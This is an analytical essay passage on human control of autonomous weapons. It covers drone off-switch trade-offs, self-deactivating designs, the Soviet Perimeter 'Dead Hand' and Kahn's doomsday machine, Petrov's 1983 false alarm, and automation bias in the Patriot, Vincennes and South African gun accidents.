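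The middle position fits the evidence best. NPR's description is accurate for most attack drones in Ukraine, whose pilots still mark the target, but it cannot be true of the V2U if that drone has no means of communication. Common Dreams treats the Zaporizhzhia case as more settled than it is. Some of this disagreement may never be resolved because, as Small Wars Journal points out, a drone without a link may leave no video or operator's log to check.

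### When an owner keeps the switch

A simple calculation shows when leaving out the off-switch makes sense for the owner. Let *p* be the chance that a stop command averts a failure, and *L* the harm it would avert. Let *q* be the chance that an enemy triggers the stop, and *V* the value the owner then loses. The owner should keep the switch if

*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Suppose *p* is 1%, *L* is 100 and *V* is 10, with *L* and *V* in the same unit. The switch is then worth 1 on average. If *q* is 5%, the expected loss to the enemy is 0.5 and the owner should keep the switch. If *q* is 15%, the expected loss is 1.5 and the owner should leave it out. The expected loss equals the switch's worth when *q* is 10%.

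Jamming lowers the left side, because a stop command that does not arrive prevents no harm. With the invented figures from the previous section, jamming reduced the chance that a stop command works from 82% to 50%. If *p* falls in proportion, the left side drops to about 0.6. The risk that a transmission gives away the operator adds to the right side, even if no enemy ever forges a command. If it adds 0.2 and *q* is still 5%, the right side comes to 0.7, and the owner drops a switch that was clearly worth having in quiet conditions.

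Codes like Frankel's reduce *q*, but they protect missiles better than drones, because missiles sit in guarded silos and submarines while drones crash behind enemy lines. Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia landed almost intact. If a thousand drones accepted the same stop code, the enemy could learn from one wreck how to stop them all, and *V* would be the value of the whole attack. A separate code for each drone would limit the loss to one aircraft, but someone would have to manage thousands of codes during a war.

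Most of the harm may also fall on people other than the owner. If the owner bears only 30% of *L*, then even when *q* is 5% the switch is worth 0.3 to the owner, less than its cost of 0.5, and the owner will leave it out. For everyone together it is still worth 1. Better information would not change the decision, because the owner has calculated correctly. The best argument for outside rules is that a treaty, a law or a threat of punishment might change it by making the owner count the other 70%.

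Real decisions seem to follow this pattern. The people who died in Zaporizhzhia were Ukrainians, and the Russian officers who sent the drone bore little of that loss. Friendly fire, by contrast, harms the weapon's own side. One manufacturer in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* could enable automatic firing on its weapon but is leaving it off until it knows when automatic firing is safe for friendly troops.

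A serious weakness of the calculation is that nobody knows *p* or *q*. Failures that a stop command would avert are rare, and *q* depends on spies whom the owner has not caught. Officials may therefore fall back on a standard that McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described to Frankel when he said that a president would want to hear that there was "no risk". No off-switch with a radio link can meet that standard, and neither can a missile without one, because it might be launched by mistake. But officials have lived with the risk of a mistaken launch for so long that they may no longer think of it as a choice.

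### Weapons that stop by themselves

Self-deactivation is a good reply to much of the military case. A self-deactivating weapon becomes inert after a set time or under a set condition, so it needs no radio link to stop and gives an enemy no stop command to forge. Designers can base the deactivation on a clock, fuel, position or an expiring permission.

A timer has the smallest drawbacks of these for the owner. It does prevent some useful attacks, because a weapon that shuts down after an hour will miss a target that appears ten minutes later. A timer can also fail, and what happens then depends on its design. If the timer must set off a charge to disable the weapon, the weapon stays dangerous when the timer breaks, but a mine whose fuse needs electricity becomes inert when its battery runs down, even if everything else in it has failed.

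Limited fuel works in the same way and is hard to override with software. It already limits the danger from a Harpy to several hours. But limiting fuel also reduces range and time over the target, so the limit tends to grow as engineers improve the weapon, and it hardly constrains a ship that can stay at sea for months. A drone that runs out of power also comes down with its warhead. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and anyone who finds such a drone has to treat it as a bomb.

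Geographic bounds restrict a weapon to an area its owner chooses. The owner gives up targets outside the area, and the weapon must be able to determine its position. An enemy can jam or imitate satellite navigation signals, and a weapon that miscalculates its position may attack outside the boundary without its software detecting an error. The Russian drones avoided this problem by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, but one of them still hit a building on the way to its target. A boundary also does not protect anyone inside it. Kokhanovskyy said of his test that everything the drones found in the zone would be destroyed, which would include a soldier trying to surrender or a family that had stayed behind.

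In a related design, a missile would destroy itself if it went off course, with no command from the ground. The US Navy has considered this for test missiles, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves*. Such a system could destroy a working missile if a sensor failed. It also would not address the accident that worried Frankel, because a missile launched without permission may stay on course.

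None of these designs lets the owner respond to events after launch, such as a ceasefire. Renewable permission comes closest. The weapon may attack only if it has received a valid authorisation within, say, the last 30 minutes, so the owner can stop it by sending nothing. A jammer can then no longer keep the weapon fighting, but it can disarm the weapon without knowing any code. In the earlier formula, *q* becomes the chance of being jammed for half an hour. If that is 90% near the front, the expected loss is 9, and the owner would accept the design only if *p* were above 9%.

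Ordinary drones already behave somewhat as if they had expiring permissions. StrategyPage says a jammed drone will land or return to its launch point, depending on its programming. Armies bought terminal guidance because they were losing too many attacks to jamming, so they are unlikely to accept expiring permissions on short-range drones.

The design suits slower weapons better. An uncrewed ship that patrols for months could miss several messages without harming its mission, and its permission could last a day. An enemy would have to block its communications for a full day to disarm it, and an owner who wanted it to stop would wait at most 24 hours instead of months.

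## Weapons meant to deter because they cannot be stopped

In the cases so far, the owner gives up the off-switch because an enemy might exploit it. Nuclear strategists found that an owner might also give it up to deter an enemy, who may fear a weapon more if its owner cannot stop it.

Suppose one country destroys another's capital and other cities in a surprise attack, and a few of the victim's missiles survive. Firing them would kill millions of people and save nobody, because the attack has already happened. A surviving leader might decide not to fire, and the threat of retaliation is less likely to deter an attacker who expects this.

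The economist Thomas Schelling gave a general answer to this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He argued that people can gain in a conflict by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy can no longer hope to scare it away. Similarly, in a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who tears out the steering wheel and throws it from the window leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing, but this works only if the other driver sees it happen in time. On this reasoning, a machine that retaliates automatically removes the attacker's hope that a leader will hold back, provided the attacker knows about the machine and believes that nobody can turn it off.

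### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the Air Force, described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagined that for about $10 billion a country could bury a device able to destroy all human life. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. A Soviet leader could not hope that the president would hesitate, because the president would have no part in the decision.

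Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable, according to a summary of his book from the Hudson Institute, the think tank he later co-founded. The machine meets the first three standards better than any real weapon could, and Kahn assumed it would be fairly cheap. But a programming error could set it off, and nobody could control it.

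Kahn's main objection concerned control. He accepted that the machine might give deterrence its best chance of working, but asked what would happen if deterrence failed anyway. Five bombs launched by a rogue commander would trigger the machine as surely as an attack by the whole Soviet arsenal, and nobody could intervene before everyone died. Putting people in charge of the trigger did not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any Western government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that much power over the world.

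Kahn also considered a version that would punish lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected one. Kahn expected the Soviet Union to rush to build its own machine and publish its own list. The first item on each list would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine, so the two sides could not both obey.

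Kahn was surprised by how unanimously people rejected the idea. He worried more about the Homicide Pact Machine, his name for a milder arrangement in which an attack automatically leads each side to destroy the other. It has many of the same faults, and he thought it was dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

Stanley Kubrick borrowed the doomsday machine for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and added another fault by making it secret. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recalls in an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW that the film's Soviet leader installs the machine before telling anyone about it. A bomber sent by a rogue American commander then triggers it. A secret doomsday machine cannot deter anyone but still carries the full risk of an accident.

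### How certain does retaliation have to be?

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the victim does not retaliate and loses 100 if it does. If *r* is the chance of retaliation, the attack is worth on average

10 × (1 − *r*) − 100 × *r* = 10 − 110*r*

The attacker's expected payoff is negative once *r*, the probability of retaliation, exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. The expected loss is 45 when *r* is 50%, 89 when it is 90%, and 100 when it is 100%. An attacker willing to accept an expected loss of 89 would probably also accept one of 100, so making retaliation certain adds very little deterrence.

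Schelling made a related point about threats that "leave something to chance". The risk that a crisis might get out of hand can be enough to frighten an enemy, even if a country does not promise certain destruction.

Automatic retaliation helps most when a country's leaders are easy to kill or when both sides expect war. If an attacker believes that a surprise strike on the other side's leaders would cut the chance of retaliation to 5%, the attack is worth 4.5 on average, and a machine that restored the threat would prevent it. If a government thinks its enemy is about to strike first and expects to lose 60 by waiting, it will attack unless *r* is above about 64%. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) similarly conclude in *A Stable Nuclear Future* that countries that doubt their ability to retaliate are the most likely to accept risky automation.

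The drawback is the chance of a false launch. If a machine has a 0.5% chance each year of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one false launch in 30 years is 1 − 0.995^30, or about 14%. A country that used such a machine to raise the chance of retaliation from 90% to 100% would accept about a one-in-seven chance of starting a nuclear war for almost no extra deterrence. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rate. But the risk of a mistake accumulates every year, while certain retaliation helps only if someone is seriously considering an attack and would otherwise go ahead.

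### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as the Dead Hand, resembles Kahn's Homicide Pact. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them, or cut their links to the missiles, before they could order a reply. The United States had a similar fear, and presidents gave some generals and admirals authority to launch if they lost contact with the national leadership. Blair (2014), a nuclear specialist and former missile officer, writes that Soviet political culture was too centralised for such delegation. The Soviet Union instead dug deep bunkers and built Perimeter.

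Most accounts agree on the outline of a Perimeter launch:

1. The leaders activate it in advance. In peacetime Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. A "preliminary command" from the leaders connected the system and gave at least one reserve command post permission to act if they died. This was not yet an order to fire, so they might have issued it fairly early in a crisis.

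2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory by detecting light, radiation, pressure and tremors in the ground.

3. The command post checks whether it can still reach the leaders and the General Staff, the body that directs the armed forces.

4. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, the post may order the launch of command rockets, which carry radio transmitters.

5. The rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order with the codes that unlock the missiles. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their crews.

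On 13 November 1984, the Soviet General Staff tested a system for relaying launch orders by rocket. It sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which sent the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence watched the test but at first saw nothing unusual about it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, pieced together what had happened from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The test showed that the relay worked, but it could not show whether a person would have to approve a real launch.

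### Who would have made the final decision?

Former Soviet officials contradict each other on this. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), includes a 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces. He said the sensors would trigger the command rockets and nobody would need to push a button. He added that the system was normally off and the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

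Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told researchers for the same study in 1993 that his team had designed this sensor trigger but that it "was never realized". He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on the advice of a trusted general. Hines and colleagues identify that general as Korobushin, who may therefore have prevented the automatic system he had described as real.

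Other accounts describe people in the bunker but differ on how much they could decide. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team had to carry out some mechanical steps and that everything else was automatic. For *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who knew the system. According to a passage of that article quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, launch authority would go to whoever was on duty in the bunker, possibly a minister or a 25-year-old officer. That person could decide not to fire.

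Podvig says that no outsider knows how much freedom the crew had. But he cites Soviet documents indicating that leaders discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but gave it too little support and never operated it. His account is probably the most reliable, because it rests partly on documents and agrees with that of the man who says he designed the trigger. Still, as Podvig warns, the written record is thin, and much of what outsiders know comes from memoirs and interviews.

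*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited in 2001, explains how the rejected version would have worked. Leaders would have activated it at the first signs of an attack. The command post would then have launched the command rockets automatically unless it received an order to stop within a set time. Leaders could have cancelled the launch if they learned that the alarm was false, but the missiles would still have been launched if the leaders were dead.

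The rejected Soviet design treated silence as an order to fire, whereas the weapons with expiring permissions described in the previous section stop if they receive no signal. A broken cable or a jammed radio could therefore have started a nuclear war. If a stop command worked 82% of the time, as in the invented figures used earlier, nearly one false activation in five would end in a launch. According to the chapter, the planners took into account the chance that nobody could stop the process once it had begun, which was also Kahn's chief complaint about his machine.

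A person in the bunker can respond to things that the sensors do not measure, such as a radio broadcast suggesting that the capital is still standing, but is still a weak safeguard. The crew would be cut off from their superiors, would know that nuclear weapons had exploded on their country, and would have been trained throughout to fire. They also could not stop the nuclear missiles after launch, since the missiles reportedly have no command-destruct system.

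### A deterrent that nobody announced

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which is odd if the system was meant to frighten Americans. Horowitz and colleagues report that former Soviet officers said its purpose was to influence their own leaders. A leader who sees an uncertain warning of an attack may feel forced to fire at once, before incoming missiles destroy the country's own. Waiting is less dangerous if the leader knows that the country will retaliate even after its capital is destroyed.

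This is the best argument for a system like Perimeter, and it differs from Schelling's. His kind of commitment works because the enemy can see that the owner has given up choices, whereas Perimeter gave Soviet leaders more time to choose. Keeping such a system off in normal times also greatly reduces the danger of an accident. If a machine with a 0.5% yearly chance of a false launch is switched on for only ten days a year, the chance over 30 years falls from 14% to about 0.4%. But Blair thought that the risk of an accidental launch clearly increases in a nuclear crisis. If the risk is ten times higher on those ten days, the chance over 30 years is about 4%.

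The Soviet Union could have announced the system later, and one idea in Podvig's documents was to tell the enemy when the automatic mode was on, to discourage a strike against the leadership. But the enemy would have had to believe the announcement. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is software, and its effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis. They compare this to tearing out the steering wheel without being able to throw it from the window. The country would have given up its ability to stop, and its enemy might still think it was bluffing.

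### What Petrov's judgement contributed

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. According to Imbrie and Buchanan in *Hitting the Books*, the system reported one missile, then two more, then another two. Sirens sounded, a screen flashed the word "launch", and the computer gave the alarm its highest level of confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from clouds.

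Petrov reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles, according to Popular Science's *A few small goofs nearly threw the world into nuclear war*. He also looked for visual confirmation of the launches and found none. A machine programmed to fire whenever the satellites indicated an attack with high confidence would have fired.

But people often claim too much for the case. Petrov later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even and had "a funny feeling in my gut". Another officer with the same screen might have reported an attack. A programmer could also have written Petrov's reasoning into software as a rule to ignore any attack by fewer than, say, 20 missiles. But someone would have had to think of the rule in advance, and an enemy who discovered it could get around it by sending 19.

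Other people could also have kept the alarm from leading to war. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. If he had reported an attack, other command centres would probably have assessed it before the General Staff called the country's leaders. Korobushin said that the military did not treat a satellite alarm as confirmed until ground radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. In 1983 the radars would have found nothing. Podvig goes further, arguing that Soviet procedure was normally to wait for nuclear explosions. On either account, someone would still have had several minutes to notice the mistake, although frightened leaders might have ignored the procedure, and 1983 was an unusually tense year.

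Even a fully automatic Perimeter would not have fired that night, because its sensors would not have detected any explosions. The Petrov case is therefore strong evidence against machines that launch on a warning, but weaker evidence against machines that wait for bombs to fall. Those could fail in other ways, for example if terrorists or a rogue commander exploded a single bomb just as a fault cut off the General Staff. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have assumed a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. Kahn's computer would hold back after a single explosion only if its programmers had set the threshold high enough.

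### A proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that faster missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between the first warning of an attack and its arrival, and might leave a president too little time to understand the attack and respond. They thought better sensors and other remedies might not be enough, and suggested an AI system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to responses chosen in advance.

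Critics soon replied that the United States did not have the problem such a system would solve. Its missile submarines can hide at sea and fire back after an attack on the mainland, so it does not need to respond within minutes. In terms of the earlier example, the chance of retaliation is already well above 9%. Lowther and McGiffin have a partial answer, since surviving submarines still need an order to fire, and a sudden strike on Washington might kill the people who can give it. But a government can also deal with that danger by giving other people launch authority in advance, as the United States did during the Cold War, and those people can still judge that an alarm is false. One risk of doing so is that a general with this authority might use it wrongly.

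Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly advocated military AI, said in September 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back. Horowitz and colleagues give a technical reason for this caution. Modern AI systems learn from examples, and there are no examples of a surprise nuclear attack between great powers. Such a system could learn to recognise an unusual event, but it could not reliably learn whether that event was the start of a war. A country preparing to strike first may also look much like one preparing to respond because it fears a strike.

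### Promises to keep people in control

Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar commitment the same year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement China had made with the United States. Russia has not made an equivalent public pledge.

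In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It asked nuclear states to keep those systems under human control, and the United States and Russia voted against it. The vote does not cancel the American promise, but it suggests that governments would rather make such promises themselves than accept ones written by others.

None of these promises comes with inspections, which would be difficult because outsiders cannot easily see what software will do. The same problem makes an automatic threat hard to prove, so a government would have almost as much trouble reassuring its enemies as frightening them.

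The Biden-Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not mention the information behind it. The American pledge of 2022 is broader because it includes the actions that inform a president. Software can influence a human decision by presenting a guess as a fact, as when Petrov's screen showed "launch" although the satellites had only measured a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that warning systems should instead show operators what the sensors measured, although operators would then need more time to interpret it.

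A promise of human control also needs to specify when the human decides. In the system that Korobushin described, leaders would activate the Dead Hand during a crisis, and sensors would then trigger the launch if they detected an attack. The leaders could claim that people had made the decision, even though they had made it before anyone knew whether an attack would come. To rule out such a system, a pledge would have to require that a person decide whether to launch after the alleged attack.

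## Whether people can use an override in time

A promise that a person will decide means little if that person has no time to think. The same is true of weapons that can fire on their own unless someone objects, such as the Phalanx gun. According to The Conversation, its operator sees an abort button, and the gun fires if nobody presses it. The veto window is the period in which pressing the button can still stop the gun from firing.

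Within that window, the supervisor has to notice that the weapon has picked a target, identify it, decide whether to allow the attack, and press the button if the attack should be stopped. A government that counts such a weapon as controlled assumes that a person can do all this in time. Whether that is realistic depends on how many weapons the person is watching, how long each decision takes, and how much the person already trusts the machine.

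### Fifty drones and one supervisor

Suppose one supervisor watches 50 drones, and each drone proposes a target every ten minutes. The supervisor would have an average of 12 seconds for each proposal and would make 2,400 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If one proposal in 100 is a mistake, that shift would include 24 bad targets, and a supervisor who catches 90% of them would still let two or three through.

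Even the 12 seconds are only an average, because proposals do not arrive evenly. Suppose each check takes ten seconds and the proposals come at random moments. The supervisor is busy 83% of the time, which seems to leave some slack. But if *s* is the length of a check and *b* is the share of time the supervisor is busy, a standard formula for queues gives the average wait before a check begins:

*b* × *s* / (2 × (1 − *b*)) = 0.833 × 10 / (2 × 0.167) ≈ 25 seconds

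Including the check itself, the average proposal takes 35 seconds. If the drones wait for approval, some targets will have moved by then. If they attack after 30 seconds unless someone objects, some attacks will go ahead before anyone has looked at them. In the worst case, many proposals arrive together. If ten drones spot the same convoy at once, the supervisor has three seconds for each.

Ten seconds is also very little time to identify anything. If a proper check takes one minute, 50 drones create five hours of work every hour, so the military needs at least five supervisors working without breaks. Hiring them would reduce one of the attractions of drone swarms, which is that they need few people.

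A supervisor can also have too little to do. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) points out that people lose concentration when a machine works very slowly, such as an uncrewed vessel crossing the deep ocean at a few knots. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, described the work of air defence crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

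### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Vane was writing about the Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. His email prompted a study by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that the system cannot fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort the missile in flight. The Patriot has a human in the loop only in semi-automatic mode, although The Conversation classes it as a human-in-the-loop weapon.

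During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that automatically answers a coded radio signal, but the Tornado's did not answer, most likely because its power supply had failed without triggering a warning in the cockpit.

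According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide and then launched the missile themselves. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought that waiting could have prevented the accident, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have killed the crew. They also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence.

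Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that people could check again before anything fired. The second shootdown happened under this rule. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it.

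The crews had two ways to stop this attack. The tactical director unintentionally removed the first by taking the launchers off standby, and nobody tried the second, which was to abort the missile in flight. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting. Hawley thinks this judgment relied on hindsight, and he doubts that the launch crew even knew for certain at the time that they had hit an aircraft, since the screen had shown a missile.

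### How a reliable machine misleads its crew

The Patriot's computer rarely made this kind of mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign, and judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that time, and Patriots mistakenly shot down two, or about one in 20,000. The rate was higher among flights that came near a Patriot, because many of the 41,000 never did.

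American Patriot units fired on only 11 targets in all, and two of them were friendly, a share that Hawley puts at 18% in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a tiny rate of false alarms was enough to produce that share. A crew that sees the computer classify thousands of aircraft correctly will naturally come to trust it. But before firing, the crew needs to know how often the computer is right when it reports a missile, and it was right much less often in those cases.

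The Army had encouraged this trust. The crews' working culture, as Hawley quotes it, was "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but training did not cover this. The Army had also trained Patriot officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that the officers' skill at tracking everything else in the air had declined.

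Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He says a senior technical specialist on the 2003 investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, but the Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions. It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. It also blamed poorly performing identification equipment and weak data links between air defence units, problems that even a more attentive crew would have faced.

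*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes of such accidents even further back, in the way armed forces buy and develop software. In one of its cases, which did not involve firing a weapon, the destroyer USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. Confusing controls can keep people from pressing the right button, and designers have to fix that problem before an accident happens.

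### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The best-known case of a failed human check happened on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, fired only after the captain gave the order and a sailor pressed the button that authorised it. The captain could have prevented the launch by withholding the order, without needing an override.

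The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the events from the data tapes of the USS *Vincennes*. The captain decided to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the airliner. He had known of it as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and had less than a minute for the final decision. During this time the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and it was turning hard to aim the other.

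The first mistake was identifying the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. An operator announced this after detecting a military identification code, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. His equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so he may still have been picking up signals from the airport.

The second mistake was that crew members reported the airliner descending and speeding up, as an attacker might. The tapes show it climbing past 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on a display in front of him but did not check it. The captain's large screens could not show altitude in real time. A medical team that interviewed the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who expect an attack tend to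 dismiss information that does not fit.

One officer jumped up and correctly said "possible COMAIR", short for commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the identification did not change. On a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, two crew members identified the aircraft as an airliner. Their captain, who was not fighting gunboats at the time, decided that it was no threat to his ship.

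Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the decision. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Both considered the captain's decision reasonable given what he had been told. But the investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data.

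The case is therefore a poor example of people trusting a machine too much, because the machine had the right altitude and the people around the captain replaced it with a wrong one. It also counts against the view that adding a human decision always makes a weapon safer, because a crew with several minutes to decide can still make a worse decision than the data on its own consoles would support.

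### The South African gun

In October 2007 an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Newspapers reported that an officer tried to shut the gun down but could not. If so, this accident differs from those involving the Patriot and the *Vincennes*, where nobody tried to stop the attack.

Early reports blamed the gun's computer, but the South African military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. If the inquiry was right, the gun never selected the soldiers as targets, so a better targeting program would not have saved them. The accident is better evidence that an override can come too late. A twin-barrelled gun of this type fires about 18 shells a second, so even a person standing beside a working switch could hardly react before the gun had done serious harm.

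### Why people accept a machine's suggestion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, demonstrated it in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and was usually right. They did worse at monitoring than those without one. They missed problems that the computer failed to point out, and followed wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

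Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, safe at home, so the experiment cannot show how a frightened crew would behave. But it suggests that a short introduction to a system could make its operators trust it too much.

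The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fits this pattern fairly well, although the Army had also trained its crews to trust the computer, which makes it hard to separate psychological bias from obedience. Hawley traces the bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier, and he warns against blaming the operators.

The American government accepts that a person's presence does not guarantee judgement. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement to other states in which American diplomats said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgement, if any. Hawley says the military's requirement for "positive human control" has often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console, and that an automated system with a badly trained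 crew is in practice fully automatic.

Better training should help. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications and had them practise with cases like the two shootdowns. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the courses were not much longer, that the Army moved people to other jobs before they were truly proficient, and that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script. He doubts that any training can keep people reliably alert through long periods when nothing happens.

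### Deciding before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that people should exercise control before the veto window, when they can decide without time pressure what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which rests on justified trust in how the machine will perform. The Conversation makes a similar distinction between a "firing loop" and a "policy loop", in which people write the rules the weapon will follow.

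The Tornado case supports this reply. The Patriot's software used very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, because programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Someone could have made that change weeks before the war, and it might have saved the aircraft without asking a crew to make a better decision in one minute. Planners could also have routed returning aircraft away from the Patriot batteries.

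But the broad criteria were also a form of control before launch, and people chose them badly despite having plenty of time. Commanders had also planned the standby rule as a precaution before the F/A-18 shootdown, and it failed because one person did not know, or forgot, how it interacted with automatic mode. A bad rule can also do more damage than one operator's bad decision, because every weapon that runs the same software will repeat the mistake.

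Limits on time, place and target type work best when the surroundings are simple and change slowly. A commander can be fairly sure what a weapon will hit if it may attack only incoming missiles over open sea for the next 20 minutes, but much less sure if it may attack "military vehicles" in a town over the next three days. Geographic limits and timers also need engineering that works, as explained in the earlier discussion of self-deactivation.

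Devitt proposes a more formal version, which she calls an *advance control directive*. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can write down which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. Before a mission, commanders would study how the weapons behave in simulations, trials and exercises. They would slow down simulations of fast weapons enough to follow each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones enough to watch months at sea. They would then sign a directive setting out what the weapon may do and who is responsible for it.

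This would be better than having a supervisor approve a strike every 12 seconds. Commanders would have to think before a battle about cases they might otherwise first meet during it, and investigators could later compare what a weapon did with what its commander had authorised. Devitt leaves the specific legal requirements and limits to others, and says it is an open question whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

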